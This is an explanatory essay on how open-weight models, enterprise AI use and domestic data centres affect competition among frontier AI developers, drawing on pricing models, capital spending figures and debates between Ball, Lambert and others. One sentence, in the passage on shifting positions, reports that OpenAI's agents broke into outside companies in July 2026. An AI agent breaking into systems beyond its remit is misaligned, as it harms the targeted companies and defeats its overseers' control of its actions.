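# Open Models, Domestic AI Infrastructure and the Race Between AI Developers

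## What racing, openness and AI infrastructure mean here

An AI race is a competition among organisations that train large AI models, in which each one decides how fast to move and how careful to be partly out of fear of being overtaken. Leading competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. People have argued for years about whether this competition moves too fast. A narrower argument about access grew sharper during 2026. Anyone can now download capable models, ordinary businesses use AI in their daily work, and governments want data centres in their own countries. Some observers think these developments intensify the race. Others think they remove the reward for winning it, or give the leader room to slow down.

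Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. A developer is a company or state body that trains its own large models, which excludes the far larger number of firms that only use them. The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, recounts that the company gave a model named Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The frontier advanced even though hardly anyone could use the model. Diffusion is the spread of existing capabilities through an economy. It can be rapid even when the frontier is not advancing, so Anthropic treats building the best models and adopting them domestically as separate fronts of the competition.

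### A race and its three measures

A race in the sense above requires rivals close enough to worry about, but not a finishing line. Anthropic cautions against the word "race" because it suggests one, whereas the rivalry between the United States and China may go on without either side winning. A developer with no close rivals may still work fast, for profit or out of curiosity, but it can stop to check its work without being overtaken.

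Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by pressing on no matter what the other does, so both press on. How well the comparison fits AI depends on what the players gain and fear, and wider access may change both.

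A race has three measures: how fast the frontier improves, how many developers are close behind the leader and how close they are, and how much care each developer takes. Care is the hardest to observe from outside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions some of what care involves: how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

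The measures can diverge, as an invented example shows. Three developers lead the field. Alder is first, Birch is two months behind Alder, and Cedar is five months behind Alder. Alder earns $10 billion a year from customers who pay to use its model, $6 billion of it from routine work such as summarising documents. Cedar sells little because few customers want to pay for the third-best model, so it lets anyone download its model.

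Within a few months, half of Alder's routine business has moved to the free model, and Alder's income has fallen to $7 billion. It had planned to start its next big training run in March but now can't afford it until June, so the frontier advances more slowly. Meanwhile, two small developers that had been eighteen months behind Alder build on Cedar's model and come within six months of it, and the leading group grows from three developers to five. Alder also expects free models to match its next product soon after launch. To have more time to sell at a good price before that happens, it cuts safety testing from eight weeks to four.

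Cedar's release slowed progress at the frontier, brought in more competitors, and made the leader less careful. Someone who looks only at the frontier will say the release slowed the race, while someone who counts competitors will say it sped the race up, even if they agree on all the facts. These effects could also go the other way. Alder's investors might decide that only a model far ahead of the free one can still be sold, and put in more money. Birch might conclude that launching early is no longer worthwhile, and test for longer.

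Alder's haste has a real-world counterpart. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that developers earn good margins only for a few months after releasing a model (quoted on Willison's weblog, 2026). After that, he said, the model falls behind the frontier and competition pushes prices down, so every week of delay shortens the time in which a developer can recover its costs. Ball's employer faces these incentives itself, and his argument is not evidence of how much testing any developer has given up.

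### Degrees of openness

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful output. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats their availability as the key factor in whether a model is open or closed, and everything else as a matter of degree.

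Outsiders can use a closed model only as a service, either through the owner's website or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Claude and the models behind ChatGPT work this way. The owner sees the requests, can refuse some, sets the price, and can change or withdraw the model at any time.

The owner of an open-weight model releases its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, train it further on private data, or remove its safeguards. The owner cannot undo the release. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, pointed out to GZERO Media that a user can keep running an old version privately even after the developer has found a serious vulnerability in it.

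A few organisations go further and publish the training data and code as well, so that others can repeat the work and not just use the result. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped to build the OLMo models, classes OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia as fully open. He places chip maker Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data, somewhere short of that. Full release is rare among the well-known models, and much of what newspapers call "open source" AI is open-weight AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition of open-source software and found that none included the recipe for its data that the definition requires.

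Permission to download a model does not always include permission to use it commercially. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. The licence of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert adds that courts have not yet tested much of this. These terms could matter a good deal for the race, because a developer can give its weights to students and small firms and still earn some income by charging large hosting companies.

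These degrees of openness affect rivals differently. A competitor with only the weights can adapt a finished model, but with the data and code it can also learn how to make another. CSET notes that replicating a model typically requires nearly all its components and the details of its development, so a lagging developer that downloads the weights may catch up for a while without gaining the means to keep up.

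Developers can also copy some of a closed model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model's service. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, which Moonshot denied. Stout (2026) observes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the alleged route ran through an American company's API and did not involve open weights. Closing a model makes it harder to copy and gives the owner a chance of noticing attempts.

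### Machines for training and machines for use

Domestic AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, power supply and locally run models within a country's borders and under its control. The term covers two activities that need not go together: training frontier models, which takes very large numbers of the best chips working together, and running existing models (inference), which can be done almost anywhere.

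The second activity can require little hardware. In Mozilla's figures for 2026, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the leader on a common index of model ability, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below. A hospital with one server therefore has a sort of domestic AI infrastructure, though not enough to train a frontier model. Most enterprise AI, meaning AI that organisations buy or run for their own work, needs no more than that. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service among the jobs that cheaper models can do, while companies keep the premium ones for their hardest problems.

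Large data centres blur the distinction. Anthropic stresses that developers need computing power both to train models and to serve customers, and the advanced chips can do either. In the remarks that Willison quotes, Ball says that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies, and that the builders count on a worldwide market. So income from ordinary use also helps to pay for machines that could train the next frontier model.

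In the short run, though, customers and training compete for the same chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Lambert's *Kimi K3*, in the Interconnects newsletter, describes Chinese developers as having far less computing power than American ones but also, until recently, fewer customers to serve, so a larger share of that power could go to training. Serving many customers may therefore leave a developer with fewer chips for training frontier models this year but help pay for more chips next year.

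If developers agreed to halt frontier training for two years while data centre construction continued, the unused chips would form an overhang, meaning spare capacity that allows a sudden jump once training resumes. Whether a new data centre counts as contributing to the race therefore depends as much on who may use it later, and for what, as on how it is used when it opens.

### Where the two camps come from

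Accelerationists think that faster AI progress is good on balance and that nobody should hold it back. Slowdown advocates want frontier development to go more slowly than it does under competition. Both positions existed before 2023, but their best-known texts appeared that year.

The slowdown side published first, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, described an "out-of-control race" but said they did not want to halt AI development in general. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, but no such pause followed.

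Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, answered with two manifestos. The first, published in June 2023 and summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, urged companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could, with no barriers to open-source AI and with the aim of Western dominance over China. The second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), followed in October. It defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and listed deceleration among the enemies of progress. The moral argument is that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, so any delay means more people die. That argument is serious if the danger from AI is small. But the pause letter's signatories thought the danger might include loss of control of civilisation, and the manifesto, which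 calls "existential risk" one of the labels of a campaign against technology, does little to show that they were wrong about that.

By 2025, advocates of slowing AI development were making stronger demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released that October, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed, and the first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political broadcaster Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, writes for the institute that the signatories want controllable AI tools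 for health, energy and education. Both the letter and the statement concern frontier development rather than the diffusion of AI, and neither proposes a rule on downloadable weights.

### Why the camps do not match open and closed

Accelerationists and slowdown advocates do not always judge open models by whether they speed up or slow down frontier AI development. Andreessen wanted open-source AI to spread freely, and Lambert lists e/acc ("effective accelerationism", an online movement) among the supporters of open models. But Ball, in a July 2026 post reproduced by onusoz (2026), calls such models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment, and is surprised that accelerationists cheer for them.

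Ball suspects that accelerationists like open models because no government can effectively control them. Lambert attributes their support to commercial interests, since investors want to protect the companies they have backed, and large firms gain when a product that customers need alongside their own becomes cheaper. A simpler possibility is that many accelerationists care about the diffusion of AI at least as much as about the frontier, in which case supporting open models fits their goals. Lambert fits neither camp, because he accepts that open models slow investment at the frontier and welcomes the extra time, but still wants American companies to make the best models.

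Advocates of a slowdown also hold mixed views. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay of September 2026. In the sequel, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project would slow development further. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research at once and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would have development resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Amodei is therefore closer to Andreessen on the wish for a national lead than to many who signed the pause letter.

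Positions also shift with events. Axios describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leading proponent of acceleration. After OpenAI's own agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for pacing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked for the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

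### Four questions in dispute

People who argue over access disagree partly about how it affects developers' rewards. A free substitute may reduce what a developer can earn by being ahead, which may lead it to invest less or to race harder for whatever premium is left.

They also disagree about how many contenders open weights add to the race. Open weights help people who want to use AI, but they don't supply the chips, data and skilled staff needed to train frontier models, so it is uncertain how many of the new users will become contenders.

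The dispute over computing power is whether business demand and domestic data centres mainly add to the stock of chips that can train frontier models or mainly keep those chips occupied with other work.

The last question is how free models affect the leading developer's ability to slow down. A developer two years ahead can, if it chooses, take months for extra testing and still be ahead. Free models that are nearly as capable may remove that margin, or they may make the lead worth so little that the developer would not mind giving some of it up.

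## Do free models shrink the reward for racing?

A developer pays for a frontier model before earning anything from it, and recovers the cost by charging customers more than the model costs to run. When customers can get a nearly equal model free, they won't pay as much extra for the better one, so the developer has less profit to spend on its next model. Investors who expect this to continue will value the company less, which makes it harder to raise money. With less profit and investment, the developer buys fewer chips, and the frontier advances more slowly. Each of these steps is plausible, but any of them might not happen.

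### Ball's claim and Lambert's reasons

The best-known statement of this argument is Ball's post calling open models decelerationist, which onusoz reproduced. Ball wrote it on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He said open models deter capital expenditure (capex), which is company spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Ball gave almost no reasons, and many readers took the post as a claim about AI in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *On Kimi K3* that Ball meant the capabilities of the largest frontier models, not how widely people use AI.

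Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out that OpenAI sells closed models and faces growing price pressure from Moonshot and DeepSeek. The company would benefit if people who like fast progress turned against free models. But Ball wrote in favour of open-source AI in 2024 and helped put support for it into American policy, and Mowshowitz finds the post consistent with Ball's views before he joined OpenAI. Ball's job is a good reason to check each step of his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

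Lambert has spent years building open models, so he has the opposite interest, but he thinks Ball is right. In Interconnects, he gives the reasons Ball left out. Strong free models leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest. They also lower what investors think these companies will eventually be worth, which hurts later fundraising. Lambert expects both effects to delay the most powerful models, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the world's most valuable companies.

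He separates this from diffusion, which he thinks free models speed up by lowering the price of any given level of ability and letting businesses adapt a model to their own work. He still expects adaptation to take a long time, because each business has to do it for itself, whereas closed developers sell finished tools. Adaptation may also have little effect if closed models get so far ahead that nobody wants to adapt a weaker one. Lambert still welcomes wider use, but Ball fears that a world dominated by open models ends with the state providing AI as a public service, which he calls a "dystopian hellscape".

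### When a free model cancels an upgrade

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, put the question into a small mathematical model in 2024. Let f(x) be what a model that cost x to train is worth to one customer for one day. The best open model cost x, and a single company sells a closed model that cost more, y. Customers can always use the open model for nothing, so they will pay at most f(y) − f(x) per day for the closed one. With n identical customers over m days, the company's revenue is

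nm(f(y) − f(x)).

A better open model raises f(x) and lowers this revenue, as Ball and Lambert would expect. But a company deciding whether to train a still better model, z, cares about how much revenue the upgrade would add:

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y)).

The open model has dropped out. The company earns less whether or not it upgrades, and the upgrade is worth as much as before.

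This changes if the open model is about to overtake the closed model that the company already sells. Suppose that after k days the open model improves to x′, which is better than y but worse than z. Without the upgrade, the company earns nk(f(y) − f(x)) in the first k days and then nothing, because customers can get something better free. With the upgrade, it earns nk(f(z) − f(x)) in the first k days and n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)) in the rest. The upgrade therefore adds

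nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)),

which shrinks as x′ improves.

In a 300-day example, an open model is worth $10 per customer per day, a closed model $14 and a planned upgrade $17. The open model may improve after day 100. The upgrade costs the company $800 per customer.

| Open model after day 100 | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Gain from upgrade | Gain less $800 cost |
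|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $10 | $1,200 | $2,100 | $900 | $100 |
| Rises to $13 | $600 | $1,500 | $900 | $100 |
| Rises to $15 | $400 | $1,100 | $700 | −$100 |

If the open model rises to $15, the old closed model earns $4 a day for 100 days and then nothing. The upgraded one earns $7 a day for 100 days and then $2 a day for 200. The upgrade adds only $700, so the company doesn't make it. If the open model stays at $10 or rises only to $13, the company does upgrade. A catch-up after 100 days is plausible, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months.

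Taylor concluded that, under these assumptions, better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. In the $13 case, the upgrade is still worth making even though the company's revenue falls by $600. Taylor's model assumes the company can always find the money for a profitable upgrade, but a real company that had counted on that $600 would have to borrow it or sell shares. The fundraising problems Lambert worries about could therefore prevent an upgrade that is profitable in Taylor's model.

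By the same arithmetic, an open model that rises to $15 reduces the gain from any upgrade worth at least $15 by $200. An upgrade worth $24 would add $2,800 instead of $3,000, but one worth $15 would add only $100 instead of $300. A company in this position might skip small upgrades and release only big ones, so customers would see fewer releases, with larger improvements between them.

Free models could also lead companies to do less safety testing. Suppose the $17 upgrade costs $650 per customer, so it is still profitable if the open model rises to $15, and each day of extra safety testing before launch costs the company another $3 per customer. The company can test for 83 days before the upgrade stops being worthwhile if the open model stays at $10, but for only 16 days if the open model is going to reach $15.

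Taylor simplified a great deal by assuming a single closed developer and leaving out the cost of running a trained model. Unless their models were better at different work, two closed developers with equally good models would undercut each other until neither made much money. A free model would then have little profit left to destroy.

### What free models cost to use

Companies charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. At launch, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, 2026). But K3 uses many tokens per task. In tests by Artificial Analysis, cited by The Decoder, it cost $0.94 per task, only slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some closed models cost even less per task. The venture capital firm Wing, in *Kimi*, lists OpenAI's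 mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.55 and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at $0.31.

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. Seven companies were soon offering to run the model for customers, and most charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that free weights save a hosting company the cost of research, but the company still has to pay for chips and electricity every time someone uses the model.

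Stratechery adds that a shortage of chips was keeping prices high. OpenAI and Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted their models, so they charged far more than the models cost to run. Companies that host free models need the same scarce chips, so they cannot undercut OpenAI and Anthropic by much. If chips become plentiful, free models could cut those margins much more than they did in 2026.

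Stratechery expects the leading developers to make up for lower prices by selling more. Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that costs $2 to run, which leaves $8 towards training. If free models force the price down to $5, each sale leaves $3, and the developer needs about 2.7 times as many sales to pay the same training bill. Stratechery thinks this is realistic because it expects use to grow much faster than training costs. Lambert's argument holds only if demand grows more slowly than Stratechery expects, or training costs grow faster.

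Prices fell after K3. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models on 30 July, three weeks after launching them. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* puts the cuts at 80% for Luna, the cheapest model in the family, and 20% for Terra. PitchBook (2026) had listed Luna at $6 per million output tokens on 17 July, so the new price was about $1.20. OpenAI did not cut the price of Sol, the most capable model in the family. Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 and, according to The Stack, cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5.

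K3 may be only part of the reason for these price cuts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that customers were moving to cheaper Chinese models, but OpenAI said that it had made its systems more efficient. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already considering cuts on 11 June, five weeks before K3, because it expected Anthropic to make them. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* mentions cheap new models from Meta and SpaceX in the same weeks. The deepest cut came where free substitutes are closest, as Taylor's formula would predict, but cheap closed models compete there too.

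Prices over a longer period give less support to the idea that free models steadily push margins down. The investor Tunguz found that OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then risen again by mid-2026, more than a year after DeepSeek released its R1 model. GPT-5.5 was priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Tunguz suggests that developers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is short.

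Customers are also changing what they pay for. The Next Web reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, priced building a web browser from scratch in two ways. It cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 doing everything, and $1,339 with Cursor's own model doing part of the work and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 doing the rest. A closed developer can therefore keep its premium on the hardest part of a job and still lose most of the revenue from the whole job. Taylor's model cannot represent this because it assumes that all customers are identical and that each buys one AI model.

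### How a squeezed developer might respond

A company with thinner margins may spend more to escape the competition. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) mentions the view that American developers need to move faster and stay well ahead of Chinese ones. It also describes another response, in which a developer keeps its best models private and uses them to build its own software businesses. This would prevent rivals from training on the models' outputs and customers from comparing the models with free ones. The frontier might advance as fast as before while outsiders see less of it.

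There is some evidence for the first response. Mowshowitz recalls that R1 forced other developers to release models and features sooner than they had planned, and to show users the steps of their models' reasoning, as DeepSeek did. He also thinks that open releases have historically helped others catch up with the frontier, since everyone can build on them. He guesses that the loss of profit would outweigh these effects only if developers had to publish all their frontier models, which is a much stronger condition than the one Ball was writing about.

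Taylor's model rules out this kind of haste because it assumes the company cares only about sales. Real developers also want prestige and need to attract skilled staff, so a company whose best AI model has just fallen behind a free one may rush out a replacement that barely covers its cost.

Optimism may delay the effect on spending too. Founders of AI companies tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, and so do many of their investors. Lower profits across the industry caused by free models might not change their plans for years if each expects their own company to be the exception.

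Ball himself names another possible source of money. He says that while he worked in government, accelerationists lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that open models slow AI progress. If taxpayers replace private investors, progress at the frontier may not slow, and a government that fears a rival's lead may keep paying regardless of profits.

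### Why chip and cloud companies like free models

AI models and chips are complements, products that people use together, like printers and ink, so a chip company gains if models are cheap. Semafor notes that the most capable version of K3, a free Chinese model, needs a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, so the excitement over K3 is good news for Nvidia's shareholders. The investor Gavin Baker told Big Technology that two or three dominant developers with 90% margins would be bad for everyone else in the industry, including suppliers of power, chips and cloud services.

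These companies have acted accordingly. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, hoping to sell more chips and software. Nvidia and Microsoft also signed a public letter supporting open models in July 2026, according to Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026). OpenAI signed after some hesitation. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never called for a ban on open weights. Investors raised the value of Fireworks, which runs open models for other businesses, from $4 billion to $17.5 billion in seven months, according to Wing.

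So when closed developers lose profit, customers keep some of the money, and some goes to companies with a motive to pay for the next free model. The suppliers earn from AI spending no matter who does it, and they back closed developers as well. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, names Google, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the investors that committed early to buying Anthropic's shares.

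Cheaper AI may also increase demand for chips, if people use so much more of it that they need more chips than before. The Decoder cites the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. That would contradict Ball's claim about capital spending, but not necessarily his claim about the frontier. A data centre that answers routine questions with a free model adds to capital spending without training new models. Epoch AI points out that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Spending on data centres could therefore keep rising while less of it went into frontier training.

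### After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors have twice had to decide quickly whether a strong free model was bad for the whole industry. One of those times was in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and American technology shares fell. Mowshowitz thinks many people misread the cost by comparing the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had spent on computing for one training run with the entire budgets of American developers. Within two weeks it was clear that American models were still ahead.

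The feared glut of chips did not appear. Demand for computing power rose as reasoning models spread, partly because of DeepSeek's own models, according to The Decoder. Alphabet planned capital spending of $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion, and Meta planned $65 billion, up from $39.2 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. Lightwave's *Hyperscaler CapEx jumps to $127B in Q2* (2025) reports that the largest cloud companies spent $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts their third-quarter spending at $142 billion.

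Share prices fell again when K3 appeared. Gordon reports that TSMC lost 7% in a day, although it had just announced a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9%. Investors who sold chipmakers' shares were in effect betting on Ball's argument, since free models hurt a chipmaker only if they reduce spending on chips. But a sell-off in chip shares had begun before K3, so it is hard to say how much K3 added to it. The steepest fall Gordon mentions, almost 30%, was at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that also gives its models away, so investors seem to have worried most about the company with the closest substitute for K3.

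Fundraising then went well for at least one closed developer. In June 2026, before K3, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and OpenAI $852 billion (Entrepreneur, *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above its announced range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81 billion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026), and the shares rose 34% on their first day (Wheatley, *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%*, 2026).

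This seems to count against Lambert's prediction about fundraising, but he had allowed for very high valuations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that some had earlier expected a valuation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Free models may have contributed to the lower valuations, but so may worries about debt, regulation and the cost of computing, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) lists among investors' concerns before the sale.

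Combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta kept growing, reaching over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. By October the top of that range was $5 billion lower, because Microsoft's outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, unless someone seriously slows the AI market.

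### What spending would have been without them

None of this refutes Ball and Lambert's claim that spending will be lower than it would have been without free models, since that claim is compatible with rapid growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the spending of the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Suppose that without free models it would have doubled to $832 billion. Free models would then have reduced investment by $55 billion in a year, even though spending still grew rapidly.

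Timing makes the effect harder to find. Companies order chips and sign data centre leases long before they pay for them. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. Its spending in the three months after K3 mostly reflects decisions made before K3, which would have been expensive to cancel. If K3 did change any company's plans, the effect would appear in contracts for 2027 and later.

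Comparing spending with its trend before each release doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending at five large companies grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and R1 came out around the middle of that period. Growth that steady is evidence against a large, lasting shock from R1. But other things were also raising spending, above all the spread of AI agents, which use far more computing power than chatbots. Free models could have held spending back while agents drove it up, or they could have added to it if cheap models helped agents spread.

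Epoch AI's figures suggest that the effect of free models on spending might become easier to see. Until recently, the big technology companies could build data centres with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, so they could keep building even if investors expected less from AI. But their cash from operations grew by only 23% a year while capital spending grew by 70%, and Epoch AI projected that capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in, according to Fitzgerald. To keep increasing spending at this rate, they will have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. A free model that persuades lenders and shareholders that AI will earn less could then reduce spending within months, which R1 had little chance to do in 2025.

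## Do open models bring more developers into the race?

Free models may leave the leading developers with less money, but they also give other developers something to copy. A developer that is a year behind can download a strong model, read how its makers trained it, and start from there. If many developers do this, the leader has more rivals close behind and more reason to hurry. Ball's argument could also be right, since it concerns how fast the frontier advances rather than how many developers are competing.

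### Bostrom's warning about a close race

The argument that openness brings more developers into the race goes back to 2017, when most large AI developers still published much of their research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if they published even more. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and writing freely about algorithms and ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, he reasoned, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

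Bostrom worried mainly that the leader could no longer pause. If making a very advanced system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished, a developer that does this work with only a two-month lead loses that lead to someone less careful. The same goes for safety measures that make a system slower or weaker. A larger group of contenders is also more likely to include someone reckless. If each developer has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% among three developers and 65% among ten.

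Bostrom saw benefits too. Outsiders who can examine a system may notice dangers that its makers have convinced themselves aren't there. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. He called his conclusions tentative, but thought losing the option to pause was an important drawback.

His analysis also gives a reason to expect fewer new contenders than the argument suggests. When developers share ideas, a small group can win by adding one last insight, but only if ideas are the scarce resource. If computing power is scarce instead, shared ideas favour whoever owns the most chips. In 2026 chips were scarce enough to limit even OpenAI and Anthropic.

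### Weights, methods and outputs

A trailing developer can copy from others in several ways, and they don't all put the same pressure on the leader.

A new developer can build on released weights and skip the long and expensive first stage of training. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Hardly any of their makers are contenders in the race. A derived model starts at about the level of the model it was built from, whose developer is probably already training a successor. Even among the 324 better-known open models that yaroslavvb tracks in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, only 23 beat every open model before them.

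Published methods are more useful to a developer that trains its own models, but who gains depends on who publishes. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and the follower discovers how to train twice as efficiently. If the follower keeps the method secret, the leader's advantage falls to five to one. If it publishes, the leader adopts the method too and its advantage returns to ten to one, while other followers catch up with the one that discovered it. If the leader publishes a method of its own, the gap narrows instead. According to USCC, Chinese developers created some of the designs and training techniques that are now standard across the industry, so American developers have presumably gained from Chinese openness too.

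Distillation needs neither weights nor published methods, so it would continue even if every model were closed. A developer distills a stronger model by sending it a huge number of questions, throwing out the bad answers, and training its own model to imitate the rest. Open weights make this easier, because the stronger model's owner can't block the developer's account, and because the developer can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, not just the word it produced.

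A rival that relies on distillation is less of a threat to a leader that wants to pause. If the leader stops for six months, a rival three months behind that makes its own discoveries will pass it halfway through. A rival that learns mainly from the leader's answers will roughly catch up and then have nothing better to learn from, unless some other developer has moved ahead. Bostrom's warning is therefore more serious where rivals share methods than where they copy outputs.

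### How much distillation explains

American officials think that distillation explains a lot of China's progress. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models. In September, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing so on an industrial scale. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data that Chinese developers train on.

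Distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5 can't fully explain Kimi K3's performance. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Fable 5 arrived in June and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, less than seven weeks later. The first stage of training a model as large as K3 probably takes months, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only near the end, though it could have learned from older American models before that. K3 also beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website or app that users see). A model that only imitated Fable would be unlikely to do that.

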